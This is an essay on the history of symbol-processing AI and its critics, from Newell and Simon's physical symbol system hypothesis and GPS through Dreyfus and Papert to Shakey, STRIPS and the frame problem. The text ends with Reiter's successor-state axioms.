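# Symbol-processing AI and its critics: why skepticism about logic-based systems arose and whether it was justified

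## What symbol-processing AI is and what its builders claimed

In symbol-processing AI, or symbolic AI, a program stores facts about a task as explicit symbols and works on them with rules that a person can read. Most AI researchers took this approach from the 1950s to the 1980s. Luger's *Current AI* (2025) surveys early programs, including one that proved theorems of propositional logic, one that solved secondary-school geometry problems and one that played checkers. Their builders hoped that the same methods would lead to a machine with the general intelligence of a person. Philosophers, neural-network researchers and roboticists replied that they would not. The dispute is over whether manipulating symbols by rules can produce general intelligence, and whether intelligence requires it.

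Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, who had written some of the first such programs, gave the approach its best-known statement in their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. In the printed version, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they treated every new program as an experiment. The builder runs the program, watches what it does and then looks inside it to see why. They also offered their view of intelligence as a hypothesis about the natural world that evidence could disprove.

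### Symbols, structures and processes

Newell and Simon defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as a component of a larger pattern, called an expression or symbol structure. The symbols in a structure are physically related, such as by being next to each other. A physical symbol system contains a collection of these structures and the processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. "Physical" means that the system obeys the laws of physics and that engineers could build one. The definition is not limited to the symbols people use, so a brain and a computer could both satisfy it.

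Suppose that block A sits on block B, and B sits on a table. A program might hold three structures in memory: ON(A,B), ON(B,TABLE) and CLEAR(A), which means that nothing is on top of A. ON, A, B, TABLE and CLEAR are symbols. Their order matters, since ON(B,A) has the same parts as ON(A,B) but describes a different pile. The program might also have a rule for moving a block to the table: if memory contains ON(x,y) and CLEAR(x), delete ON(x,y) and write ON(x,TABLE) and CLEAR(y). With A for x and B for y, the rule replaces ON(A,B) with ON(A,TABLE) and adds CLEAR(B). The rule works for any two blocks because x and y are placeholders.

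So far only patterns in memory have changed. Designation connects the pattern A to a wooden block. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. If a program uses A to look up the block's position and steer a gripper there, A designates the block. Inside a computer, the simplest example is a memory address, which gives the machine access to whatever the location holds. Newell and Simon traced their idea of a symbol to list processing, a 1956 programming technique in which lists held the addresses of other lists. An editor's note in a later reprint of the lecture limits designation to such relations within the computer. But the lecture also places the system in a wider world of objects, and the AI researcher Nils Nilsson later used this broader reading to defend the hypothesis.

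An expression can also designate a process, and a system can interpret the expression if it can carry out that process when given the expression. For example, MOVE(A,TABLE) might name the procedure that runs the gripper. A program can then reach MOVE(A,TABLE) as the conclusion of its reasoning and execute it. Rutgers' *Lecture 2 Quotes*, a set of university teaching notes on the 1976 paper, describes interpretation as central to the theory because it lets a system use information in an open-ended way.

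Newell and Simon added further conditions. A symbol may designate any expression, and some expression must exist for every process the machine can perform. The system must be able to build any expression and change it in any way. Expressions stay as they are until something alters or deletes them, and the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of them. A thermostat fails these tests. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, but nothing in it can combine one bend with another to form a new structure. As Newell and Simon said, a general-purpose computer comes very close to passing, and they did not think they were proposing a new kind of machine.

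### The hypothesis and the three claims

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ..." They used "general intelligent action" to mean action of the same scope as a human being's, so playing one game well would not count. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and the demands of its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

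The sentence makes two claims. The sufficiency claim is that people can organize any large enough physical symbol system so that it shows general intelligence. The necessity claim is that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon assigned the sufficiency claim to AI researchers, who would test it by choosing a task that calls for intelligence and building a program to do it. They assigned the necessity claim to psychologists, who would test whether symbol processing explains human thought, for example by recording people as they reasoned aloud and writing programs that took the same steps.

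Work on symbolic AI usually rested on a third assumption, which is not part of the hypothesis. This engineering claim is that people can write the needed symbols and rules by hand. Newell and Simon's own examples show how much work that would take. They estimated that a chess master recognizes something like 50,000 patterns on the board, and they expected any program of that strength to need very large stores of knowledge, which someone would have to supply.

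Someone would also have to choose how the program represents its problem. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a checkerboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners, leaving 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 tiles, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover it. A program that tries out arrangements faces a hopelessly long search. A person may notice that the missing corners have the same color but every tile covers one square of each color, so the tiles cannot cover the board. Newell and Simon admitted that how a program could find such a representation for itself was largely unexplored.

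A critic can refute one of the three claims without refuting the others. If a machine without symbols became generally intelligent, the necessity claim would be false, but a symbol system might still be able to do the same. If hand-written rules never sufficed and a machine learned the right ones from data, that would refute the engineering claim but not the sufficiency claim. The claims also require different evidence. The sufficiency claim is that some workable organization exists, so no single failed program disproves it, though a long run of programs failing for the same reason makes it less believable. The necessity claim covers every intelligent system, so one counterexample disproves it. The engineering claim is about what human effort can achieve, so a large, well-funded failure counts directly against it.

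Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which remained important even though many diseases do not come from germs. The comparison is more modest than their definition of "necessary," which allows no exceptions. They also counted the lack of any specific rival theory as evidence for their hypothesis. That argument was reasonable in 1976, when they could point to the vagueness of the psychological alternatives, but it would no longer hold once someone built a rival that worked.

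Another difficulty with the necessity claim is how much the word "symbol" covers. The Rutgers lecturer points out that nothing in the 1976 definition requires symbols to be discrete, so patterns that represent quantities, and processes that update them by equations, seem to qualify. On that reading a neural network is a symbol system too, and almost nothing could refute the claim. Newell and Simon plainly intended a stronger claim, since they wrote that the hypothesis went far beyond the familiar point that a universal computer can carry out any computation that can be specified. It was also about the architecture of intelligent systems.

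The ambiguity persists in discussions of large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) compare these models with the 1976 hypothesis and call them purely connectionist because they represent information as lists of numbers. *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats the same kind of model as a symbolic system whose symbols are instructions in ordinary language. A useful test needs a definition between these extremes, in which a symbol is a pattern that the system can copy, compare and combine, and that can stand for something. Researchers can then investigate whether a trained network contains such patterns. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers have found intermediate symbolic representations inside language models, which nobody had put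 there. The success of these models therefore does not settle the necessity claim by itself. It is stronger evidence against the engineering claim because, as Keller and Eisenmann note, methods that learn from data have tended to beat methods designed by language experts as computing power has grown.

### Logic, search and rules

Researchers who agreed that intelligence called for symbols disagreed about how to use them. One approach, logicism, aimed to state knowledge in formal logic and have a machine act on what it could deduce. Its founding document is John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which he had presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. In a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky described the system he had in mind, the advice taker, as one that people could instruct by stating facts in declarative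 sentences as well as by giving commands in imperative ones. Given the sentences "no one can lift a block that has another block on it" and "A is on B," a program of this kind could deduce that B is stuck and move A first. A person would change its behavior by adding a sentence rather than rewriting the program.

Newell and Simon instead treated search as central. In their account, a problem consists of a test for recognizing a solution and a way of generating candidates, and a symbol system solves it by modifying structures step by step until one passes the test. The danger is combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If every step offers B choices, there are B<sup>D</sup> possible sequences of D steps. With ten choices at each step, six steps give a million sequences and twelve give a trillion.

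A heuristic is a rule of thumb that reduces the search by steering it toward promising options, without guaranteeing success. Luger's example is tic-tac-toe, where the board can be filled in 362,880 different orders. Symmetry reduces the nine opening moves to three: a corner, the middle of a side, or the center. The heuristic "go where you have the most possible winning lines" then selects the center, which lies on four lines, over a corner with three and a side with two. This removes two-thirds of the remaining search. Chess players also seem to search selectively. According to Newell and Simon, grandmasters seldom look at more than a hundred branches, while chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million or more.

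The two schools disagreed over whether a search method had to guarantee that it would find every provable result. Newell and Simon complained that researchers who wrote theorem provers, influenced by mathematical logic, had resisted heuristics when they could not prove that this guarantee would hold. The theorem provers' search trees then kept growing explosively. An objection to formal deduction as a model of thought may therefore apply directly to logicism but have little force against a program that relies on rules of thumb.

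Many symbolic systems expressed their knowledge as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match what is in memory. Luger gives an example from a toy program for diagnosing cars: if the engine will not turn and the lights stay dark, then suspect the battery or its cables. A program can also work backward from a possible diagnosis. It finds a rule that would establish the diagnosis and checks that rule's conditions, asking the user when no other rule provides the answer. Programmers can replace a faulty rule without rewriting the rest, and users can see which rule the program is trying to apply when it asks about the lights. Luger also reports critics' complaint that such programs are inflexible once the world no longer matches what the programmer encoded.

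The philosopher John Haugeland named this style of research GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence," in a 1985 book. In an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he described its basic idea as combining a large stock of factual knowledge with a flexible ability to reason from it. He chose "old-fashioned" because the approach had dominated for about a quarter of a century and younger scientists were already leaving it. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, warns against using the label for all of AI, which also includes neural networks, evolutionary programming and some kinds of robotics.

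Haugeland took GOFAI to include the view that people act intelligently because they think, and that their thinking is internal symbol manipulation. Not every builder claimed this much. McCarthy held that computation can produce intelligent behavior, but he left it to psychologists and physiologists to find out how far the human brain works digitally. He defended something close to the 1976 hypothesis's claim that symbol processing is sufficient for intelligence, without committing himself to its claim that symbol processing is necessary.

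### Neural networks and the critics

The main rival to symbolic AI was the artificial neural network, which Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe as a set of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of its link, adds up the results, and turns the total into its own level of activity. The activity of unit j is f(Σ w<sub>ij</sub>a<sub>i</sub>), where a<sub>i</sub> is the activity of each unit i that feeds into it, w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight of the link between them, and f is a fixed function. To use the network, one sets the activity of the input units and reads the result off the output units. To train it, one compares that result with the desired one, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce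 it. The usual way to work out these effects is backpropagation, which carries the calculation from the output back toward the input. After many examples the network may do the task well, although no one has written a rule for it. A large language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text.

Connectionists, who hold that intelligence arises as neural networks learn, rejected the claim that symbol processing is necessary for intelligence and the practice of writing knowledge by hand. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn answered in 1988 that networks could not explain how people combine ideas, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) defends the same objection. Phenomenologists, philosophers who begin from a close description of experience, argued that skilled people mostly respond to a situation without consulting facts or rules.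 The phenomenologist Hubert L. Dreyfus, writing with his brother Stuart E. Dreyfus, a professor of industrial engineering, saw Newell and Simon's 1976 hypothesis as an old rationalist picture of the mind turned into an empirical claim. Theorists of embodied cognition and situated action held that intelligence depends on a body acting in a world and on the immediate situation more than on stored plans, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines to support this view. Disillusioned insiders such as Terry Winograd had written symbolic programs but came to doubt that the methods would extend beyond the small worlds in which they worked.

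Not all of these critics claimed to have shown that symbolic AI was impossible. Haugeland, for example, told Pagondiotis that he did not know whether any argument proved the problem of common-sense knowledge unsolvable in principle. He based his conclusion on how the research had stalled, and gave more weight to its neglect of perception and skilled action than to combinatorial explosion.

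## The General Problem Solver and Hubert Dreyfus's attack on it

Newell and Simon had been building symbolic programs for twenty years when they published their hypothesis. In 1956, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, they completed the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It worked backward from a theorem, searching for axioms or earlier theorems that would yield it. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85.

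The Logic Theorist could only prove theorems in logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon designed its successor, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to separate the method of solving problems from the facts about any one task. The method, means-ends analysis, begins by comparing the current state of a problem with the goal. GPS picks a difference between them and looks in a table for operators, or permitted changes, that might reduce that kind of difference. If an operator cannot be applied to the current state, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the state so that it can, and works on the subgoal in the same way.

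The online guide *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* lists the program's steps on a short logic problem, in which GPS has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R."

1. R is on the wrong side. For differences of position, the table suggests a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or." GPS applies it and gets "(not-P implies Q) and R."
2. The left part now contains "implies" where the goal has "or." GPS considers a rule that exchanges an "or" for a negated "and," but this rule does not accept an "implies." Making it fit would mean removing the "implies," which is the very difficulty GPS is trying to solve. GPS rejects the subgoal as no easier than the one it came from.
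3. GPS tries another rule, which turns "A implies B" into "not-A or B." With not-P in place of A, the result is "(P or Q) and R."
4. P and Q are in the wrong order. The swapping rule gives "(Q or P) and R," which is identical to the goal, and GPS stops.

The rejection in step 2 is a heuristic that keeps the program from piling up subgoals forever. The method is not specific to logic, and GPS also solved the puzzle of missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. But for each new task, people had to supply the objects, the operators and the table of differences. Newell knew that this was a weakness. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) recounts that after the first burst of programs, Newell worked increasingly on the inflexibilities that kept them from growing into a general theory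 of the mind.

### Simon's predictions

Simon was more confident in public. In 1957 he told a meeting of operations researchers that the world now contained "machines that think, that learn and that create," and that they would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence he offered. One computer designed small electric motors from customers' specifications, another played fair checkers, several knew the rudiments of chess, and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon then predicted that within ten years:

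- a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

Simon and Newell published the forecasts in a 1958 article. In an email with the subject line *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon still referred a questioner to the whole article for the reasons behind them.

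### Dreyfus's case against digital computers

Hubert Dreyfus, then teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attacked these forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, the research institute whose computer had run the Logic Theorist. He began by describing the field's record as early success followed by stagnation. Newell, Shaw and Simon had announced a chess program in 1958, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. The builder of a geometry program had written in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, and none had. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting usable translations. Pattern-recognition programs could handle little more than Morse code and hand-printed letters.

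Dreyfus next claimed that people avoid these difficulties through abilities that programs lack. One is fringe consciousness, the use of information at the edge of awareness. He quoted a chess player who, thinking aloud, began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended." Newell and Simon themselves had pointed out that chess players examine few positions, so Dreyfus concluded that this player could not have checked every piece and its defenders in turn. In his view, cues from the whole board had drawn the player's attention to one area, and only then did the player start working through moves. A defender of the programs could reply that the player searched unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if unconscious search worked so well, the player would switch to a slow and clumsy conscious version.

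A second ability is telling the essential from the accidental, and here Dreyfus drew his evidence from GPS. Newell and Simon had compared its steps with the remarks of a student solving the same logic problem and listed five discrepancies. At one point the student noticed that he had misapplied a rule and went back to correct it, which they admitted GPS had no mechanism to do. They had also designed a planning version that first solved a simplified problem without the minor details. To build it, they sorted the logic's twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that the programmers had done the insightful part themselves before the program ran. This is his best point against GPS, and Newell and Simon conceded much the same in 1976 with their checkerboard example.

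People also tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a test site, and listeners interpret the phrase only as precisely as they need to. Dreyfus borrowed his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation. In "The box was in the pen," said of a child's toy box, the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out, since people know too many such facts for anyone to list. According to Dreyfus, recognizing faces or artistic styles requires all three abilities together.

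Such gaps might have shown only that the programs were immature. Dreyfus therefore also argued that digital computers could never close them, because computers need complete and unambiguous data. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod or the jockey may have just quarreled with the owner. A program that examined every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the decisive fact. This is an early version of the problem of relevance that researchers soon met in robotics. Dreyfus found a similar problem in language. Each word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context, so a machine that must fix every meaning exactly has no word it can fix first.

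Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it. But he wrote that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long. He then sorted intelligent activity into four kinds.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Success |
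| Simple formal: exact rules and manageable calculation | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, mathematics in which a fixed procedure settles every question | Success |
| Complex formal: exact rules but too many possibilities | Chess, go, mathematics in which no such procedure exists | Slight progress |
| Non-formal: meaning and context matter and nobody has spelled them out | Riddles, real translation, loosely defined problems, distorted patterns | Failure |

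Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on complex formal and non-formal activities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort," of which the brain was the only known example. He recommended that people and computers work together until then.

In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus traced the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain operates, at some level, with something like a computer's on-off switches. Dreyfus had already cited evidence in 1965 that connections between nerve cells combine signals by degrees.
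- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on separate pieces of information by following formal rules.
- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can capture all intelligent behavior, whether or not people follow those rules.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, which a programmer could enter one at a time.

Rejecting the psychological assumption casts doubt on the claim that intelligence requires symbol processing, but a symbol-processing machine could still succeed by methods that people do not use. Dreyfus also had to defeat the epistemological assumption to rule this out. His attack on the ontological assumption applies most directly to writing knowledge by hand. If the importance of each fact depends on the situation, adding more facts does not determine which ones the machine should use.

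### Papert's reply and the chess game

Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a memo as harsh as the report. He accused Dreyfus of what he called the superhuman human fallacy, demanding that machines do what no person can. A computer that ignores the horse's allergy will sometimes lose its bet, as any human bettor will.

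Papert's other main charge was that when Dreyfus could not imagine a procedure, he concluded that none existed. Papert answered the argument about words and context with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. The value of each unknown depends on the other, yet anyone who knows algebra can find that x is 100 and y is 1. The example shows that mutual dependence alone does not rule out a procedure, but not that anyone could write the corresponding equations for English. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

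Papert did better where Dreyfus had made specific claims. Dreyfus had written that a machine could not see a drawing of a transparent cube as facing first one way and then the other. Papert replied that an existing MIT program, which combined ambiguous local clues in a line drawing to identify solid objects, could do so after a trivial change. Dreyfus had also explained the success of checkers programs by saying that all possibilities could be explored as many as twenty moves deep. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven. At that rate there are 7<sup>20</sup> sequences of twenty moves, or about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup>, and a computer that examined a million a second would need some 2,500 years. Checkers programs therefore had to be selective too, so checkers and chess, which Dreyfus had sharply distinguished, differed only in degree.

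Papert denied that the field had stagnated. He argued that Dreyfus had relied mostly on an anthology of early papers and had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from small, error-ridden programs on weak machines. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. He thought that intelligence depended on large amounts of knowledge, so the main obstacles were money and the number of talented programmers. He also defended Simon against the charge of hiding the failures in chess, pointing out that Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the existing programs mediocre four months after the article that Dreyfus called misleading, and that Dreyfus had quoted this description himself.

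In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game beside his statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess." Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting the future. That is a fair defense of the quoted sentence. He never wrote that computers could not play chess, and he granted that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. But in his report he also listed chess among the activities in which significant progress required a different kind of computer, and he said that the boundary might be near. Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital machine, so it was good evidence against both claims.

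### How the forecasts turned out

None of Simon's predictions came true by 1967. Dreyfus had disputed the ten-year forecast when leading researchers thought otherwise, and he was right. But he was wrong about how far the same methods could eventually go.

The theorem Simon had predicted came in October 1996, from EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and," "or" and "not." The logician Alfred Tarski and others had failed to settle the question. EQP proved that the equations were enough after about eight days of computing. It derived new equations from old ones by fixed rules, without a neural network, and used heuristics to decide which to work on next. The proof came 29 years after Simon's deadline, in the kind of mathematics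 that Dreyfus thought required intuition as well as calculation.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips and scored them with a formula its designers had built with help from grandmasters. Its victory settled Papert's question about computing power and refuted the claim that chess needed a non-digital machine. It also supported Dreyfus's view of human players, since a person who considers a hundred positions cannot be playing the way Deep Blue did. The case against heuristic search as a theory of how people play chess was therefore much stronger than the case against it as a way to build chess programs.

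Simon's other two predictions are harder to date. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but Simon had forecast acceptance by critics, which is a stronger result. Psychologists now use many computer models, though most theories in psychology still do not take that form.

The non-formal activities are the hardest test, because Dreyfus expected digital computers to fail at them completely. By 2025 and 2026, large language models were translating ordinary prose fluently, answering riddles and explaining why the pen in Bar-Hillel's example is a playpen. Similar networks identify faces and objects in cluttered, distorted images. Software agents accept loosely worded requests and select the relevant files without being told which ones they are. These systems make mistakes, some of them strange, but Dreyfus's forecast that computers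 would fail in principle was false. In the complex formal area, AI systems had by 2026 gone far beyond the Robbins conjecture, to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### Whether neural networks vindicate Dreyfus

Neural networks do this non-formal work, and almost all of them run on digital computers, which store each weight with a limited number of digits and calculate in discrete steps. Dreyfus had written that the digital computer lacks tolerance for ambiguity "by definition," so these networks show that he was wrong on the point he stated most firmly.

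Dreyfus's description of the machine he wanted fits trained networks much better. He approvingly quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had asked for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities." A trained network does roughly this. It treats similar inputs similarly without a list of defining traits, and a language model adjusts its representation of each word to the surrounding words. Dreyfus could also have appealed to his own distinction between a device and its simulation. He argued that a chemical solution reaches equilibrium without calculating anything, even if a computer can calculate the result step by step. Similarly, the digital computer might be only the medium in which a different kind of machine runs.

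That defense works for part of his account of human thought, but not for his forecast. He had considered whether computers could simulate non-digital processes and dismissed the idea as impractical. He also underestimated learning. The pattern-recognition researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser had complained that no program could generate its own features for telling patterns apart. Dreyfus thought that even this diagnosis was too optimistic and that the real difficulty lay deeper. Much of the progress he thought impossible has since come from networks that learn their own features. Bar-Hillel was closer to right when he wrote that machines would not consistently translate well until they could learn in a sophisticated sense.

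When neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, Dreyfus welcomed them as an alternative to hand-written rules but remained doubtful. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart suggested that a network might have to share much of the brain's structure, and perhaps have human needs and a human body, to generalize as people do. Language models have none of these, although they learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who do.

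## The robot Shakey and the frame problem

The General Problem Solver worked on puzzles that could be fully described in a few lines. From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California tried similar methods on Shakey, a robot that moved around real rooms. Shakey stored its information as sentences of formal logic and planned using a theorem prover, so it was an early practical test of logicism. It also ran into what John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. When a machine acts, some of its sentences about the world become false but most stay true, and the system has to determine which.

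### Shakey and its world

Shakey was a wheeled platform with a television camera and a range finder on a movable head. Touch sensors like a cat's whiskers detected collisions, and a large computer controlled the robot by radio. The project's reports, reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), describe its surroundings as "real, but contrived." The only objects were blocks and wedges, which the team painted plain red, grey or white. Uniform lighting and pale walls removed most shadows, and the floor tiles had no visible markings. Still, at steep camera angles, a routine that checked for a clear path mistook the texture of the tiles for obstacles. The team called its first step toward general machine vision "very small indeed."

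The world model was a list of logical sentences about doors, walls, rooms, objects and the robot. For instance, INROOM(BOX1,RCLK) meant that the first box was in the room with a clock on its wall. For one set of experiments in seven rooms, the model began with 170 sentences, which the team considered very large for the time. A planning program called STRIPS used these sentences to work out a sequence of actions, and a second program, PLANEX, carried it out and checked the results.

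In one filmed experiment, Shakey received a typed order to block a doorway with a particular box. STRIPS produced a five-step plan that led through an intermediate room. The experimenters then put an unexpected box in front of the door Shakey was heading for. A vision routine located the box and added it to the model, and PLANEX found a route through another room that fitted the same general plan. Shakey finished the job, then reused four steps of the stored plan for its next task, moving the unexpected box away. Shakey recovered from surprise better than the usual picture of a rigid symbolic robot suggests, though the obstacle was a kind of object it could already handle.

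Shakey was also slow. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) timed STRIPS on a model of about 160 sentences. A four-step plan took 3 minutes 5 seconds and a seven-step plan took 14 minutes 9 seconds, an early sign of the combinatorial explosion. Reusing parts of earlier plans cut the time for the second problem to 4 minutes 37 seconds and let STRIPS find an eleven-step plan that it could not find otherwise. Those times cover only planning. According to Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, Shakey needed hours to form and carry out a plan, and managed it only "on a very good day."

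### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes had developed the situation calculus, a notation for reasoning about actions. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a whole situation, so the machine has only some facts about it. Each fact names the situation in which it holds. INROOM(BOX1,R2,S0) means that the box is in room R2 in situation S0, and result(a,s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s.

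Suppose that the robot is in room R1, the box is in R2, and door D1 connects the two rooms. An effect axiom for going through a door might read: if INROOM(ROBOT,r1,s) and CONNECTS(d,r1,r2), then INROOM(ROBOT,r2,result(GOTHRU(d,r1,r2),s)). Let S1 be the situation after the robot has gone through the door. The axiom implies that the robot is in R2 in S1, but not that the box is still there. The box could have left the room as the robot came in without contradicting the axiom, so the robot cannot deduce that there is anything there to push. The designer has to add a frame axiom, which states that an object other than the robot stays in its room when the robot goes through a door.

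McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem while trying to prove that one person could telephone another by looking up the number and dialing it. The proof failed because nothing showed that the caller still had a telephone after consulting the directory. They repaired it with an assumption they admitted was ad hoc, and pointed out that *n* actions and *m* properties might require *mn* statements that an action leaves a property unchanged. With 10 actions and 100 properties, that is 1,000 statements. If each action changes five properties, 950 statements are still needed to rule out changes that no person would have considered.

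They tentatively suggested some solutions. A designer could list what each action changes and have the machine assume that everything else stays the same. Or the logic could include a word such as "normally," so that a conclusion would hold unless there was evidence against it. Neither idea was ready for use. Bertram Raphael of SRI surveyed the approaches in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (Raphael, 1970) and wrote that he had no solution to present.

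### How STRIPS avoided the frame axioms

The Shakey team chose to list the changes each action makes. STRIPS described each action by a precondition, a delete list of sentences to remove from the model, and an add list of sentences to put in.

| Action | Precondition | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOTHRU(d,r1,r2): go through door d from r1 to r2 | The robot is in r1, and d connects r1 and r2 | The robot's old room | INROOM(ROBOT,r2) |
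| PUSHTHRU(b,d,r1,r2): push object b through door d from r1 to r2 | The robot and b are both in r1, and d connects r1 and r2 | The old rooms of the robot and b | INROOM(ROBOT,r2), INROOM(b,r2) |

Nilsson includes a worked example in which the robot has to fetch a box from the next room. The planner searches backward from the goal, much as the General Problem Solver did:

1. STRIPS tries to prove that some box is in R1. The proof fails, but it would succeed if the model contained INROOM(BOX1,R1), and PUSHTHRU can add that sentence.
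2. PUSHTHRU requires the robot to be in R2 with the box. The robot is in R1, so getting it to R2 becomes a subgoal, which GOTHRU can achieve.
3. The precondition of GOTHRU holds. STRIPS deletes INROOM(ROBOT,R1) and adds INROOM(ROBOT,R2). It does nothing to INROOM(BOX1,R2), which therefore stays in the model.
4. PUSHTHRU now applies. Afterward the model contains INROOM(BOX1,R1), and the proof goes through.

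No frame axiom appears anywhere. Ten actions need ten pairs of short lists, however many properties the model contains.

The method works only if the lists are complete, and the team soon found cases in which they were not. A sentence stating that the robot is next to a box becomes false when the robot rolls away, even if the designer of the rolling action never thought of boxes. The team therefore made each action update only a fixed set of basic facts, such as the robot's position. Each remaining sentence carried a record of the basic facts it depended on. When a program fetched such a sentence, it first checked those facts and deleted the sentence if any was no longer in the model. Another failure occurred when STRIPS generalized a plan for pushing two objects to two places. The general plan allowed the same object to be used twice, which left the model with one box in two places at once.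 The researchers had to add the condition that the objects were different.

STRIPS was a practical success, and many later planners kept its lists. But no rule of logic justifies deleting a sentence from a program's memory. Logicists wanted the right conclusions about change to follow from the sentences alone, so they still had to solve the frame problem.

### The Yale shooting problem and Reiter's solution

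Logicists needed a way to state that things stay as they are unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In the 1970s and 1980s McCarthy, Raymond Reiter and others developed non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Logicists could then write a general rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless the case is abnormal, and draw conclusions by assuming as few abnormal cases as possible.

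Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University showed that this simple version gives wrong answers. In their example, Fred is alive and a gun is loaded. Someone waits and then shoots at Fred, which kills him if the gun is still loaded. The expected story contains one abnormal case, since Fred does not stay alive after the shot. But in another story the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred lives. That story also contains one abnormal case, since the gun does not stay loaded. The rule gives no reason to prefer either story, so the logic cannot conclude that Fred dies. The example was damaging because it was so small and used none of the hard features of real action. The researchers who had proposed the rule had not foreseen the result.

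One repair was to assume that abnormal events happen as late as possible, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. This fails when a machine has to explain something that has already happened. If a car left in a garage in the morning is gone in the evening, the repaired logic implies that it disappeared at the last possible moment.

Reiter found a cleaner solution in 1991. His successor-state axioms need only classical logic, and there is one for each property. Each has the same form: the property holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the shooting example, two are enough:

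- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was loaded before and the action was not shooting.
- Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not shooting a loaded gun at him.

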